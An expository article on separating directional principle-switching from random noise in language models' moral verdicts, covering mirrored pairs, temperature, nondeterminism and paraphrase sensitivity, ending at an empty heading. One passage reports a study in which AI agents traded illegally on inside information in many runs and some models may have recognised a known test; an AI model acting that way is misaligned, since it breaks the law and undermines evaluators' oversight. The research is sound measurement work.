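# Separating directional principle-switching from random inconsistency in language model outputs

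## What principle-switching is, and how mirrored cases reveal it

Principle-switching means relying on different moral principles in cases that differ only in who gains and who loses. Psychologists have studied it in political partisans, and researchers now look for similar patterns in large language models. It is harder to identify in models because their answers also change for reasons unrelated to who benefits. A model can answer the same question differently when someone asks it twice or rewords it. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of favouritism until a tester has measured these other sources of change.

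In one version of a sacrifice case, a driverless bus is rolling towards a hall where 100 trade unionists are meeting, and a bystander can save them only by pushing a company manager into its path, which will kill the manager. The second version is identical except that 100 company managers are in the hall and the bystander would have to push a trade unionist. Asked whether the push is permitted, a model that switches principles might answer yes to the first version, on the ground that one death is a smaller loss than a hundred, and no to the second, on the ground that nobody may kill an innocent person as a means of saving others.

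A verdict is the model's answer reduced to a category, here "permitted" or "not permitted". The reasons behind these two verdicts come from two rival families of moral theory. *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) summarises the consequentialist view as holding that an act's moral status depends solely on its outcomes. On the deontological view, it depends on the act itself, for instance on whether the act violates a right or a duty; outcomes matter, but moral rules outweigh them. *The motivated use of moral principles* (Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues, 2009) defines principles as general rules that apply to many different situations and that people would endorse on reflection, and both views fit this definition. The definition leaves out the tacit rules that may drive people's judgments. Similarly, the reason a model writes may not be what produced its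 verdict.

The two bus cases form a mirrored pair, which is two versions of one case that differ only in that the parties who gain and lose have swapped places. A principle switch occurs when a model relies on different general principles in the two halves of such a pair. The verdict often changes too, but a model could also permit both pushes and defend them on unrelated grounds. The preferred side is the party or conclusion that the suspected switching would favour. The tester has to name it before the test, because any difference between two answers favours somebody, so a tester who looks for a beneficiary afterwards will always find one. In the bus example, the tester suspects the model of favouring trade unionists, so they are the preferred side.

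Neither answer looks faulty alone. Bartels and colleagues cite a survey of 73 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, of whom 37% endorsed deontological principles, 27% utilitarian ones (a form of consequentialism), 22% virtue ethics and 14% none of these. With experts so divided, a reader who sees only one of the model's answers finds a respectable, long-established argument. The problem appears when the two answers are compared. Both versions involve the same act of killing and the same count of one against a hundred. Applied consistently, the first principle would permit both pushes and the second would forbid both, so something else must have produced the split.

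That inference holds only if the exchanged feature is morally irrelevant. A person who sincerely believed that managers' lives count for less could give split verdicts without contradiction. The two versions must also match in every other respect. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shifted weight among outcomes, rights and intentions from one scenario to the next, most clearly between two versions of the trolley problem. In the lever version someone diverts a runaway trolley towards one victim, and in the footbridge version someone pushes the victim into its path. Because the act itself differs, a change of principle may be reasonable. Bartels and colleagues warn more generally against reading inconsistency across situations as bias or hypocrisy, since context affects which moral considerations are relevant.

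Everyday examples usually fail this matching requirement. In *A New Science of Morality, Part 6*, Pizarro (2010) recalls that his parents defended the bombing of Hiroshima on the grounds that it saved lives, but told him on other occasions that the ends never justify the means. This gives reason to suspect that they switched principles, but the cases differ in too many ways to prove it.

### The experiments of 2009

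Uhlmann and colleagues first asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, what should influence a decision to harm someone for a greater good. Most considered race (87%) and nationality (87%) irrelevant, but only 38% said the same of the victim's age. Different answers to a pair of cases that swapped old and young people would therefore have been weak evidence of principle-switching.

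In Study 1a, 88 undergraduates read about a man who throws a very large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Half read that the victim was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic, and the rest read that the victim was Chip Ellsworth III and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested race without stating it. Participants rated whether the sacrifice was justified, whether it was moral, and how far they agreed with three general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let a few innocents die for a greater good. The researchers combined the five ratings into one index of consequentialism. Liberals scored higher when Chip died than when Tyrone did (regression coefficient b = −0.40, p = .002), while relatively conservative participants showed no difference (b = 0.01, p = .93). Because the analysis coded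 the two versions as −1 and +1, the difference for liberals is twice the coefficient, or about 0.8 on the index.

That pair changed the people saved as well as the victim. Study 1b changed only the victim's name, in a story about throwing a fatally injured man off an overloaded lifeboat. Among 176 students and members of the public, liberals again accepted sacrificing Chip more readily (b = −0.19, p = .02), and conservatives again showed no reliable difference (b = 0.05, p = .54). The researchers asked the members of the public whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, and 92% said no.

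Study 3 used a subject more likely to stir conservatives. Its 144 undergraduates read about military leaders in Iraq who ordered an attack, foreseeing but not intending the deaths of innocent civilians. In one version, American forces killed Iraqi civilians while attacking Iraqi insurgents; in the other, Iraqi insurgents killed American civilians while attacking American forces. Conservatives endorsed consequentialism more when the dead were Iraqis (b = −0.35, p = .01). Liberals showed the opposite tendency, but it was not statistically reliable (b = 0.16, p = .24). The published figures support a reliable shift in only one group in each of the trolley and military cases, although Pizarro's talk describes liberals and conservatives as moving in opposite directions in both.

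In the earlier studies the researchers had relied on participants' existing politics, but in Study 4 they tried to induce a preference. Before judging one of the two military cases, 92 undergraduates unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words about patriotism for one group and about multiculturalism for the other. When the victims were Iraqi, the patriotism group averaged 4.17 on the index and the multiculturalism group 3.59 (p < .05). When the victims were American, the averages were 3.60 and 3.93, which did not differ reliably.

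Study 4 assigned people at random, so it would be the best evidence that a preference causes the choice of principle, if its sentence task worked. Later tests of the method give reason to doubt that it did. *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues, 2018) repeated the classic experiment behind the method, which used words about hostility. In the main analysis, of 5,610 people in 22 laboratories, the words moved ratings of a character's hostility by 0.08 points, compared with about 3 in the original. *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up in 29 laboratories, detected no effect. Neither project tested patriotism, but together they make Study 4 weak evidence for a causal claim.

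None of these four experiments showed an individual switching principles. Except in Study 2, each participant judged only one version, so the differences are between groups of people. In Study 2, 38 students judged both trolley versions, in either order, on separate pages, and could not return to the first page. Their two scores correlated at .98, and 24 of the 38 showed no difference between versions. When asked whether race should count in such decisions, all the students said it should not.

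Liberals' scores depended on which case they saw first. Those who saw Tyrone first scored low on consequentialism for him (−0.45 in standardised units) and stayed low for Chip (−0.51), while those who saw Chip first scored 0.19 for both. The first case apparently fixed a principle, which people then applied to the second. The evidence for this order effect is weak (p = .032). The paper's 68 degrees of freedom equal 76 answers minus eight model terms, which suggests that the analysis counted each person's two nearly identical answers as independent evidence.

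The five studies provide plausible evidence that partisanship affects which principle people endorse, at the level of groups. The samples were small, and the critical interaction between version and politics, or between version and prime, had p-values between .03 and .05 in four of the five. The index also mixes ratings of the particular act with ratings of general principles, so it cannot separate a change of principle from a change of verdict.

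### From a single verdict to a probability

Study 2 shows that someone who has judged one version can no longer judge the other as if for the first time. Testers can avoid this problem with a model by putting each version in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier ones. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of judicial fairness, used a separate query for each version of the facts so that the queries could not influence one another. Testers can also ask a model the identical question hundreds of times.

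Repetition matters because a model's answer depends partly on chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and a sampling method selects one. The same prompt can therefore yield different text each time, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains. Repeated answers make it possible to estimate a stable quantity, the verdict probability, which is the long-run share of "permitted" answers that a model gives to one exact prompt at fixed settings. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) introduced a closely related measure called "action likelihood", which is the total probability of all the word sequences that express a choice of a given action.

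The simplest way to estimate a verdict probability is to ask a model the same question many times and count its answers. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports doing this with a GPT model and the footbridge dilemma. The model called the push impermissible in 1,023 runs and permissible in seven, so the probability of a "permissible" verdict was about 0.007. In the human study it followed, 11% of participants called the push permissible. The human figure describes how a population divides, whereas the model's figure describes how one system's answers vary.

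Testers can also read the probabilities directly from some models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* stopped generation after the prediction step and compared the probabilities of the two answer labels, a method that gives the same value every time. When the probabilities aren't available, testers have to estimate them by counting answers across repeated responses. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used 20 independent responses per estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Counting also makes sense when a model writes out its reasons before its verdict, because the probability of the verdict then depends on which reasons it wrote.

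Let y = 1 when the verdict is "permitted" and y = 0 when it is "not permitted". Version A is the version in which the act benefits the preferred side, and version B the version in which it benefits the other side. The two verdict probabilities are then

pA = P(y = 1 | version A) and pB = P(y = 1 | version B).

The estimate of pA is the number of "permitted" answers in n runs of version A, divided by n. The estimate of pB is calculated the same way from runs of version B. In the bus example, version A is the one that saves the trade unionists. For the liberals in Study 1a, version A is the one in which Chip dies and the Harlem Jazz Orchestra survives.

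### Three sources of a split verdict

Researchers have recorded model answers that look like principle switches. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 personal conflicts from an online forum where users judge who is at fault, and varied the genders of the people involved. In one conflict, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the rent and debt. When the partner was a man, Llama-70B's answer described this as a reasonable decision based on financial concerns. When the partner was a woman, its answer blamed him for putting his own financial concerns above her educational goals. Two other models also changed from excusing him to blaming him, and a fourth excused him both times. This example is close to a mirrored pair but not strictly one, because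 one party's gender changes and the two parties do not trade places. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) also describes prompts about identical misconduct that drew different explanations when the actor's gender changed.

A single case of this kind can still arise by chance. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of 150 conflicts, five times for each version, and found that 90% to 99% of runs matched the majority verdict, depending on the model and the version. Up to about one run in ten therefore gave a different verdict on an identical prompt. Their evidence for a tilt comes from the full set of comparisons, where 64% to 73% of the changed verdicts favoured women.

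Running each version of the bus pair once gives little evidence about whether the model switches principles. Suppose it answers "permitted" to version A and "not permitted" to version B. Random sampling could produce this split. If the model has a 50% chance of answering "permitted" to each version (pA = pB = 0.5), this split occurs in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of tests, and the opposite split occurs just as often.

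Wording could produce the same result. The tester may have written "push" in version A and "shove" in version B. If the model permits pushing 80% of the time and shoving 20% of the time, whoever benefits, the chance of the observed split is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The chance is also 64% if the model instead favours one side, permitting the act 80% of the time when trade unionists survive and 20% of the time when managers do, whichever verb the tester uses.

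| Source of the split | pA and pB as first written | Chance of "permitted" for A and "not permitted" for B, one run each | pA and pB after the verbs change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Wording | 0.8 and 0.2 | 64% | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Tilt towards one side | 0.8 and 0.2 | 64% | 0.8 and 0.2 |

The observed split is about two and a half times as likely under the tilt as under sampling, which is weak evidence for the tilt. It is equally likely under the tilt and the wording effect, so it can't distinguish between them. Running both prompts many times would identify the evenly divided model, because its share of "permitted" answers would settle near 0.5 for each version. But repeating the same prompts would never separate the tilt from the wording effect, since both produce shares of 0.8 and 0.2.

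To separate them, the tester has to vary the wording while keeping the parties fixed, for example by swapping the two verbs. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) applies a general form of this remedy by averaging a model's choice probability over several equivalent ways of asking. After averaging over both verbs, the verdict probability for each version is 0.5 in the model that reacts only to wording, while the tilted model's probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2. That gap does not show that the model favours a verdict and picks principles to reach it, because other causes can produce a one-sided difference.

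The sources can also act together. A model with pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.5 in every wording has a slight tilt and a lot of sampling noise. Running each version once gives a split that favours trade unionists 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and the opposite split 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). Two in five of the split verdicts would therefore go against the model's tilt.

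## Sampling variance: different verdicts on the same prompt

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the software then picks the next token by what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a "weighted random choice". Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the conversion. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which concentrates probability on the leading token, and a high temperature narrows them. Division by zero is impossible, so at T = 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding.

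Suppose a tester asks for a verdict in one token, P for "permitted" or N for "not permitted". Let d be the logit of P minus the logit of N. Softmax gives each label a probability proportional to exp(logit/T), so among answers that use one of the two labels, the share of P is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)).

A gap of zero gives 50% at any temperature above zero. The table applies the formula to two mirrored pairs. In the first, d is +0.3 when the preferred side benefits and −0.3 when the other side does. In the second, the gaps are 2 and 1. The signed shift is pA minus pB, in percentage points.

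| Temperature | pA and pB for gaps of +0.3 and −0.3 | Signed shift | pA and pB for gaps of 2 and 1 | Signed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.4% and 42.6% | 14.9 | 88.1% and 73.1% | 15.0 |
| 0.4 | 67.9% and 32.1% | 35.8 | 99.3% and 92.4% | 6.9 |
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 100 | 100% and 100% | 0 |

At T = 1 the two pairs show almost the same shift. At T = 0 the first looks like complete favouritism and the second like perfect consistency, although the second pair has the larger difference in logits (1.0 against 0.6). Temperature zero can exaggerate a small tilt or hide a larger one because the verdict changes only if the two gaps fall on opposite sides of zero. A signed shift depends on both the model and the temperature, so a tester who wants to know what users experience should use the temperature that users get.

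### When the model reasons before it answers

The formula applies when the verdict comes straight after the prompt. If the model writes out its reasons first, d varies with those reasons, and the verdict probability is an average over the arguments the model might produce, weighted by how often it produces each one.

Suppose that in the bus case from the previous section, the model at T = 1 opens with the number of lives saved in 40% of runs and then permits the push. It opens with the victim's rights in 35% of runs and with the wrong of using a person as a means in 25%, and in both cases forbids the push, so its verdict probability is 0.4. If the three openings differ in their first word, greedy decoding always picks the first argument, so at temperature zero the model always permits an act that it forbids in most runs at T = 1. Reading the label probabilities after a single piece of reasoning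 would also mislead the tester, because they would be close to 100% or 0% depending on which argument came up. In this example, both the principle and the verdict can differ between runs by chance, although nobody's gains or losses have changed.

Each rerun therefore has to include the reasoning. The number of reruns needed depends on the size of the shift the tester hopes to detect.

With many current reasoning models, the tester cannot choose the temperature anyway. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if the temperature is set to anything but the default, as Claude Opus 4.7 did. Users can still turn off Opus 5's reasoning except at the two highest effort levels. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's reasoning can no longer be turned off. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same restriction, so a tester cannot require either model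 to give a verdict without reasoning first.

Google has deprecated the temperature setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and all later Gemini models. Its servers ignore the value for now, but future model generations will return an error. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that this model also ignores it. A request for temperature zero therefore succeeds but has no effect, so testers may mistakenly publish the results as deterministic. For the earlier Gemini 3, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* only recommended leaving temperature at 1.0, because lower values might cause looping or worse performance.

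Braintrust, a company that sells tools for evaluating models, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later versions accept a temperature setting only when the user sets reasoning effort to "none", and that the original GPT-5 models reject it altogether. According to an error message that a user posted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, GPT-5 mini supports only a temperature of 1. Testers who run open-weight models on their own hardware have full control over the temperature.

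### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different answers because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

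A server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation for varying output to He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, who published it in 2025. They say the computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users do not control which batch their request joins. Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that varying server load is the main reason nearly all model services give varying output.

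*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these rounding differences are so small that they change the chosen token only when the two top scores are nearly equal. A one-token verdict therefore changes only when d is very close to zero. A model that writes hundreds of words of reasoning encounters many more near-ties, and a single changed word can change the rest of the argument. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on token probabilities and concluded that it matters less for models whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1, and for short answers, because they contain fewer tokens.

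Prefix caching can cause the same problem as batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examined this technique, in which a server stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when the same text arrives again. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes in one pass, which can alter the arithmetic even when a request runs alone. Rerunning one prompt hundreds of times creates the conditions in which a server would use its cache.

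The published figures suggest the effect can be large, though they do not concern moral verdicts. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature zero. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's blog post and so weaker evidence, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Two outputs can differ in wording and still reach the same verdict, so the second figure is a poor measure of how often verdicts change.

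Engineers can remove the batch effect with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it is slow. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that required determinism forced all 11 requests in its batch through the slower software and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. Most testers will have to accept a little variation at temperature zero and measure it. They should also alternate runs of the two versions of a mirrored pair. If all the runs of version A go out in a quiet hour and all the runs of version B in a busy one, the versions will differ in server load as well as in beneficiary.

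### How often two runs disagree

The self-disagreement rate is the chance that two runs of the identical prompt give different verdicts. Some papers call it jitter or the noise floor. If the runs are independent and each has probability p of "permitted", the first can permit and the second forbid, with probability p(1 − p), or the reverse can happen, with the same probability. The rate is therefore

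2p(1 − p).

The self-disagreement rate peaks at 50% when p = 0.5 and falls to 18% at p = 0.9. Temperature affects the rate by changing p. In the table above, the version with a gap of 1 has a rate of 14% at T = 0.4 and 39% at T = 1.

To estimate the disagreement rate from n runs, k of which return "permitted", a tester can divide the number of pairs of runs that differ, k(n − k), by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2. With 16 "permitted" answers out of 20, 64 of 190 pairs differ, or 34%. For a set of cases, the tester should compute the rate for each case and then average the rates, because a model that always permits half the cases and always forbids the other half has an average p of 0.5 even though its verdict on each case never changes.

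If a model treats both versions of a mirrored pair identically, single runs of the two versions will differ at exactly this rate, so it is the right baseline for a flip rate from single runs. Other summaries of the same reruns give different rates. For example, suppose p = 0.8 and a tester compares one run with the majority verdict of three others. The majority is "permitted" with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, so the single run disagrees with it 0.8 × 0.104 + 0.2 × 0.896 = 26% of the time.

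| What the tester counts | Formula | Rate at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two single runs that differ | 2p(1 − p) | 32% |
| One run that differs from the majority of three other runs | p(1 − p)[1 + 4p(1 − p)] | 26% |
| Three runs that are not all the same | 3p(1 − p) | 48% |

The second rate is lower than the first because majorities vary less than single runs. A tester who used 26% as the baseline for single runs of a mirrored pair would find an excess of six points even in a model that ignores who benefits. The agreement rates from the reruns by Sharma and colleagues, described in the previous section, need correcting for this difference because they compare runs with the majority of five. With two possible verdicts, their lowest rate, 90%, means that between 15% and 20% of pairs of runs disagreed.

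### Reruns and edits of 2,939 dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The study used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post three times at a temperature of 0.4. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Each model also judged 11 edited versions of every post, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, for a total of 129,156 further judgments. A flip was any verdict that differed from the most common verdict in the three original runs.

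The content edits fell into three families. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon. Persuasion edits added a remark meant to push blame towards or away from the narrator. In a separate test, the researchers changed the instructions for how to respond (the answer protocol). The last two columns below come from 100 unedited posts per model.

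| Model | Three runs not all the same | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |
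| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the first column as 4% to 13% self-disagreement and conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits falls largely within this noise. This comparison overstates how much of the flip rate noise can explain. Their noise figure is the share of posts whose three runs did not all agree, while their flip rate compares one run with the majority of three. By the formulas above, if each post can receive only two different verdicts, rerunning the original would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the noise figure. For the four models together, that is about 3% to 5.5%. The flip rate for surface edits exceeds this range in every model except DeepSeek V3, and for GPT-4.1 and Claude it exceeds even the published noise figure.

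So the surface edits probably did change some verdicts, but not all of the edits were trivial. One deleted the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and both judged that every post preserved the core conflict, but one marked unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8.

The 24.3% flip rate for point of view is far above any of these baselines. Retelling the story from a different point of view moved verdicts away from blaming one party and towards blaming everyone or no one. In 37.9% of dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. But the retold versions also had different instructions and answer labels, so part of the effect may come from the labels.

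The researchers also ran 200 of the original posts 15 times each and measured the spread of the verdicts as normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the runs agree and 1 when they divide evenly among the five categories. A 14-to-1 split scores about 0.15. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. Posts with more spread flipped more often after editing, so rerunning a post helps identify verdicts that other changes will flip. To avoid using the same run twice, the researchers measured spread on runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, which gave correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. The abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71, and the researchers do not reconcile the two.

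Persuasion cues moved verdicts in a consistent direction, which random sampling would not do. Remarks meant to blame the narrator produced 1,931 changes from clearing to blaming the narrator and 601 the other way. The most effective remark said that other people thought the narrator was wrong, and it raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Remarks meant to clear the narrator often backfired, producing 1,404 changes towards blame and 938 away from it. A narrator who claimed to have done nothing wrong received more blame. In reruns of the unedited posts, the changes were close to balanced, with 15 towards blame and 20 away. The two kinds of remark had similar flip rates (11.4% and 10.2%), so the flip rate alone would not have shown the difference between them. Some of these shifts may be reasonable, since an admission that "this isn't the first time" is evidence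 about the narrator.

Changes to the answer protocol add no such evidence, but they flipped many verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of them, and moving the instructions into the system message, a separate channel for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 had the most stable verdicts across reruns, yet it changed 39% of them when the instructions moved, with a margin of error of about ten points because each model saw only 100 posts. A model that rarely disagrees with itself across reruns may therefore still change its verdict when the question is asked differently.

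When the researchers sent the post with no instructions, 55% of verdicts differed from the original ones. This figure is less reliable because GPT-4.1-mini sorted the free-form replies into the five categories, and its labels matched those of two human raters on only 48% and 56% of a validation sample. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. Across all the protocol changes, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 changed the other way.

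Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than any edit to the story, but their samples do not quite support that ranking. The protocol test sampled four kinds of verdict equally, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The protocol sample therefore had a larger share of unstable cases, which would raise its flip rate whatever the researchers changed.

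The researchers also tested four models that reason at length before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking. Their verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time in the protocol sample, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. The researchers take this as evidence that reasoning does not make verdicts robust to the protocol. But the paper has no rerun rate for these models, so an unknown part of the 19.4% may be ordinary sampling variance.

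## Paraphrase sensitivity: different verdicts on the same question reworded

Paraphrase sensitivity is variation in a model's verdict probability across wordings with the same meaning. Rerunning a single prompt cannot reveal it. In the bus example, a thousand runs with the verb "push" would be enough to estimate the model's 80% verdict probability to within about 2.5 percentage points, but they would not show that the probability was only 20% with "shove".

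Two wordings can also give different verdicts by chance. If their verdict probabilities are p₁ and p₂, single runs of the two differ with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average self-disagreement rate of the two wordings leaves

(p₁ − p₂)².

Single runs with "push" and "shove" give different verdicts 68% of the time, while reruns of either wording differ 32% of the time. The wording therefore accounts for 36 points, the square of the 0.6 gap in verdict probability between the two verbs. If the model instead permits the act half the time under both verbs, both rates are 50% and the wording accounts for nothing. Because the gap is squared, a 10-point gap in verdict probability adds only one point to the flip rate, which makes flip rates a poor way to find small effects.

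### Separating wording from chance

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) measured how consistent models' moral choices were across question wordings, separately from their uncertainty within one wording. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. They defined paraphrastic consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, consistency equals 1 − 2θ(1 − θ), averaged over problems. Two models can both score 80% on a test with one wording per problem, but a model that solves four in five problems however they are worded has a consistency of 1, while a model that solves every problem in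 four out of five wordings has a consistency of 0.68.

Srikanth and colleagues also split the total variance in correctness into variance within problems and variance between them, and attributed the part within problems to paraphrasing. That attribution is sound for a model that always gives the same answer to the same wording. When the model samples its answers, the variance within a problem also includes chance. A tester then needs several runs of each wording and a three-way split:

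Var(y) = E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p within a case)] + Var(case averages).

Here y is the verdict, coded 1 or 0, and p is the probability that a given wording produces a 1. From left to right, the terms measure sampling variance, paraphrase sensitivity and differences between cases. If a tester uses "push" and "shove" equally often in the bus case, the variance of the verdicts is 0.25, with 0.16 from sampling and 0.09 from wording.

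Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, distinguish "Randomness Inconsistency", which they trace to sampling and numerical error, from "Paraphrase Inconsistency", which they trace to the way rewording changes the probabilities from which the model samples. They score randomness by running one prompt five times and dividing the number of distinct answers by five, and they score paraphrase inconsistency the same way over five wordings. The paraphrase score therefore includes randomness. A model that permits an act half the time under every wording would give both verdicts in 94% of sets of five, whether the tester reran the prompt or reworded it.

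### How far wording moves moral choices

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured the effect with enough runs to rule out chance. They edited a published scenario, in which an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information, in nine ways that kept the decision and its trade-offs the same. They ran each variant 300 times on each of seven models at a temperature of 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 0% of runs under certain company names and in 88.7% under other variants. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 71.3 points for Mistral Small, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. When they repeated an unchanged set of 300 runs six times, the rates differed by only 3 to 10 points.

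The comparison between types of edit uses Cramér's V, which is 0 when the choice is unrelated to the variant and 1 when the variant fully determines it. For two variants with equal numbers of runs, violation rates of 25% and 75% give a V of 0.5. The figures below are averages over the four models that broke the law at least once.

| What the edit changed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| Stock ticker, tool names, the AI system's name or the manager's name | 0.11 to 0.16 |
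| Company name or formatting | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Wording and sentence structure, alone or with other changes | above 0.53 |

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violations in any variant. Libert and colleagues could not tell whether these models reject insider trading in general or had learnt to recognise a well-known test, so they wrote three new dilemmas, about a chemical leak, a sale to a confused elderly customer and a question about a financial firm's data policy. They tested nine models on five complete rewrites of each dilemma at five levels of stakes, running every combination 100 times. At the same stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the measured action up to 99 percentage points more often under one rewrite than under another. The largest gap exceeded 50 points in eight of the nine models.

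These are each model's worst results from 15 combinations of dilemma and stakes, so they overstate the typical effect. The paper reports no check by human readers that the rewrites were equivalent. Even so, some edits as slight as a change of name had measurable effects in the insider-trading scenario.

Libert and colleagues remove sampling noise from their measure of stability, and testers can use the same correction for any set of paraphrases. The correction subtracts p̄(1 − p̄)/n from the variance of the observed rates across wordings, where p̄ is the average rate and n is the number of runs per wording. Suppose five wordings of the bus case, with 100 runs each, give "permitted" rates of 40%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 70%. The variance of these rates is 0.0125 and the expected noise is 0.0025, which leaves 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between wordings. With 10 runs per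 wording, the expected noise would be 0.025, which is more than the observed variance, so the same rates would not be evidence of paraphrase sensitivity.

### Why a mirrored pair needs a paraphrase baseline

Exchanging the parties in a case also changes its text. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, build an argument on this fact that applies to any test in which researchers edit one feature of a prompt and watch for a change in the answer. It runs as follows:

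1. To change a fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, a tester has to change words, and usually has several ways of doing so.
2. Models react to changes of wording even when the meaning stays the same.
3. The edit is therefore a compound treatment, a term from epidemiology for an intervention that combines several changes. A different answer could come from the new fact or from the new words.
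4. A harmless edit of the same size changes the words and leaves the fact alone, so it shows how much the answers would change because of wording.
5. Only a change beyond that amount is evidence that the model responds to the fact.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and the third follows from them. The fourth premise, that edits of equal length disturb a model about equally, is weaker because no paraphrase contains the same words as the edit it stands in for. Yang and colleagues accept that paraphrasing, which they liken to a placebo, is only one possible reference. They mainly claim that a tester must compare the edit with some harmless change.

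A mirrored pair avoids part of the problem because both versions contain the same words, but the words appear in a different order, which can affect the verdict. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models. Adding remarks about the weather left the models' average judgments unchanged. Reversing the order of the arguments for and against an act flipped the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, and the models tended to side with whichever argument came last. They ran each conversation once at temperature zero, so some of these flips may be noise, although noise would not consistently favour the last argument. Adding an irrelevant sentence would probably be too mild a change to serve as a baseline for a pair in which the parties swap places.

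### What happened to medical findings after the comparison

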